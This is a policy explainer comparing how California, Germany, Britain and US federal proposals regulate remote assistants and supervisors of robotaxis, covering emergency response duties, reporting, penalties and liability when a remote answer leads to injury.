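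The 30-second limit applies only to answering. AB 1777 sets no deadline for moving the car, and the operator need only be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Under a literal reading, a company could meet this requirement with a car that stays where it is. A quick answer doesn't help much if the operator can't move the car. A deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department told a city hearing in March that this sometimes happens with stalled cars, KQED reported.

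There is little evidence on whether companies comply, as neither they nor the state appears to have published answering times since July. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that ten days after the duty began, the city's first responders were still complaining that driverless cars blocked emergency routes, and a city supervisor was calling for fines. Those complaints don't show that a company broke the 30-second rule, since it can answer promptly and still leave its car in the way.

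Under a newer California rule, companies will face penalties when a robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Thirty minutes is a long time for an ambulance crew to wait, but the rule would at least penalise the worst cases.

### Who may do the job in California

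California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staffing rules to commercial fleets.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Not required | Required |
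| Driving licence | Valid | Valid, and held for three years |
| Driving record | No set standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of task |
| Fatigue | No specific rule | Company must assess the risk and say how it will reduce it |

In California, an agent who answered a question about a school bus would fall under the lighter requirements, although Koopman points out that a wrong answer can also hurt someone. Someone who passed a driving test last week could qualify as an assistant once the company had trained and certified them.

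A remote operator's licence can be foreign. The DMV confirmed this to legislators, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers of ordinary cars have no limit on their working hours, according to the same paper. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours at the wheel.

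The DMV requires a company to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available, but does not set a number of cars per operator. This is sensible in principle, because the right number depends on how often the cars request help. But a company could describe a method that works on an ordinary day and fails in a blackout, and the rules don't explicitly require it to plan for a surge.

### What companies must report

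A company that wants to run cars without a driver in California must tell the DMV what triggers a request for help, how long a response takes, and the average and maximum delay on the link. Tesla and Aurora gave Senator Markey no figure for delay, but they would have to include one in an application for a California driverless permit.

The rules don't require a company to report how often its cars call for help. The nearest substitute is a quarterly report on *immobilisations*. The California State Assembly's paper defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If a remote assistant's answer gets the car moving again, the stop doesn't count.

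This leaves out most of what went wrong in San Francisco. People had to retrieve or move Waymo's cars only about 64 times during the blackout, so roughly 96% of the stops of two minutes or more would not appear in an immobilisation report. The Austin car would not appear either, because it drove off after getting the wrong answer.

The reports will still be useful because companies have to say how long each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Information about simultaneous stops should reveal a failure like the one in Wuhan. The first reports cover July to September 2026.

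### Penalties in California

Since July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car endangered someone. The notice carries no set penalty. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as posted on Public.law, it also does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

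An earlier version of AB 1777 would have sent these cases to traffic court. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, objected that traffic penalties "are designed for individuals and not companies". It also worried that a court might penalise a manufacturer for failing to appear when it had not yet received the notice. These were fair objections to traffic court, but a fine payable to the DMV would have avoided most of them.

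The DMV's stronger power is over permits. Before April it could only suspend or revoke a permit. That step was so drastic that in August 2023 it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now limit the size of a company's fleet and the hours, roads or weather its cars drive in, or require a person in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways. The rules also let it suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's unfinished freeway recall covers its whole fleet, so the DMV could apparently have suspended all of its cars.

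Under AB 1777, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or let the company expand where and when its cars operate, unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency duties. Commercial permits have no expiry date, so an established company never has to renew one, and this sanction matters mainly when the company wants to expand. After giving 30 days' notice, the DMV can also suspend any company that breaks its rules.

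### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a *technical supervisor*, whom the Act defines as a natural person who can approve manoeuvres for the car and switch it off. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously.

The Act describes the handoff in more detail than California's rules. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor if doing so would put people at risk. The supervisor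 must also contact the passengers at once when the car has stopped in this way.

German law is stricter about stopping, too. Its minimal risk condition is a standstill with hazard lights on, in the safest place the car can reach given the traffic. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the car must reach that condition by itself. A car that stopped in a fast lane, as some did in Wuhan, would probably break the rule if it could have reached the hard shoulder.

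Germany's 2022 ordinance implementing the Act required a supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification, a suitable driving licence and training from the manufacturer. A mechanical engineer may understand a sensor fault better than a call-centre worker, but is not obviously better at seeing whether a bus has its lights on. The requirement also makes supervisors expensive, which gives companies a reason to employ few of them.

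Remote driving has its own regulation, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It covers vehicles that a person drives from a control station, as Vay's staff do. The regulation treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's ordinary duties, and also requires special training. A technical supervisor who approves a car's proposal does not count as the driver.

After a crash in Germany, the vehicle's keeper, here the robotaxi company, is liable for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation even if nobody was at fault. If the car was driving itself, this liability is capped at €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident. A driver is also personally liable unless they can show they were not at fault, whereas a technical supervisor is liable only if the victim proves negligence. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

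### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates companies more than the individuals who work as remote operators. It divides responsibility between two roles, though one company could hold both. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over.

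The regulator will be able to fine either body or order it to correct a problem. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone later dies or suffers serious injury. This would be relevant to a case like Cruise's, in which staff didn't tell regulators that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

Regulations have to supply most of the detail, including what training and staffing an operator needs. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, operator licensing does not yet apply in December 2026.

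The rules on compensation are more settled. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays for injuries the vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle is autonomous if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. A car that acts on a remote assistant's answer would still meet that definition. Ordinary rules on drivers would apply if someone steered the car remotely, because it would no longer be autonomous.

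### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no federal standards for remote operators of cars, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in March 2026. Its report argued that operators should generally hold American licences, that overseas staff add unnecessary risk, and that the public deserves to know how often operators help, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes common procedures for fires, crashes and road closures. The same month, the federal car safety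 regulator told robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and expected changes by the end of July (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026).

California has the most detailed standard of any state, but a weak federal rule could lower it. California's law, AB 1777, provides that federal safety regulations prevail where they conflict with it.

Companies object to all three of the senator's ideas. On location, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told San Francisco's supervisors that having remote staff abroad "had no implications" in the blackout. He was very likely right, because the cars waited minutes for a free agent, while the extra distance adds a tenth of a second each way. On licences, Waymo says it trains its agents in American road rules. That is a reasonable answer if the training works, which a regulator could check by testing the agents on American road scenes,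 wherever they live.

It is harder to accept the objections to disclosure that intervention rates are trade secrets and aren't comparable. When California set its rules on immobilisations, it could have written one definition for everybody and kept the figures confidential.

### Who answers for the injured child

The child's family starts from a quite different position under each of the three bodies of law. The British row describes the law with the 2024 Act fully in force.

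| | Who pays the family | The person who answered "No" | Can an AI model do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whoever the family can show was negligent or made a defective car | No special rule | Not as a "remote assistant", but no rule clearly forbids it |
| Germany | The keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault | Liable if the family proves negligence | Not as technical supervisor |
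| Britain | The vehicle's insurer, without proof of fault | Ordinary negligence | The Act doesn't clearly require a person |

In California, the family would probably sue the company both as the employer of a careless agent and as the supplier of a car that followed bad advice. The company must carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, so there should be money to pay damages, but AB 1777 doesn't settle who is at fault. The state defines a driverless car's "operator" as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". That might be the company, or conceivably the passenger who pressed the start button, but the definition doesn't naturally fit an agent who answered one question halfway through a trip.

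The German family would have the easiest claim against the company and a weaker one against the supervisor. The Act doesn't quite fit the event, because it describes a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre, whereas the Austin operator answered a factual question. A court would probably treat the "No" as approval to drive on, since the car used it that way. The manufacturer might have to explain why the car didn't stay stopped despite the answer. In Britain the insurer would pay first and then dispute fault with the operator and the self-driving entity, so the family wouldn't have to resolve Koopman's question of whether a person or a program made the decisive error.

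The rules have more gaps if an AI model replaces the human agent. California defines remote assistants as natural persons, so its rules on licences and training wouldn't apply to a model. The DMV might treat the model as part of the car's driving system, which the company has to justify in its safety case, but this isn't written in the rules. A company could therefore let a model decide whether its cars should pass a school bus, though AB 1777 would still require a human to answer the emergency telephone when firefighters call.

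German law would still require a human supervisor, though a model could suggest which manoeuvre to approve. The family's claim against the keeper would be the same either way. In California, replacing the agent with a model could make the claim harder, because there would be no careless employee to blame and the family might have to prove that the software was defective, using records that the company holds.
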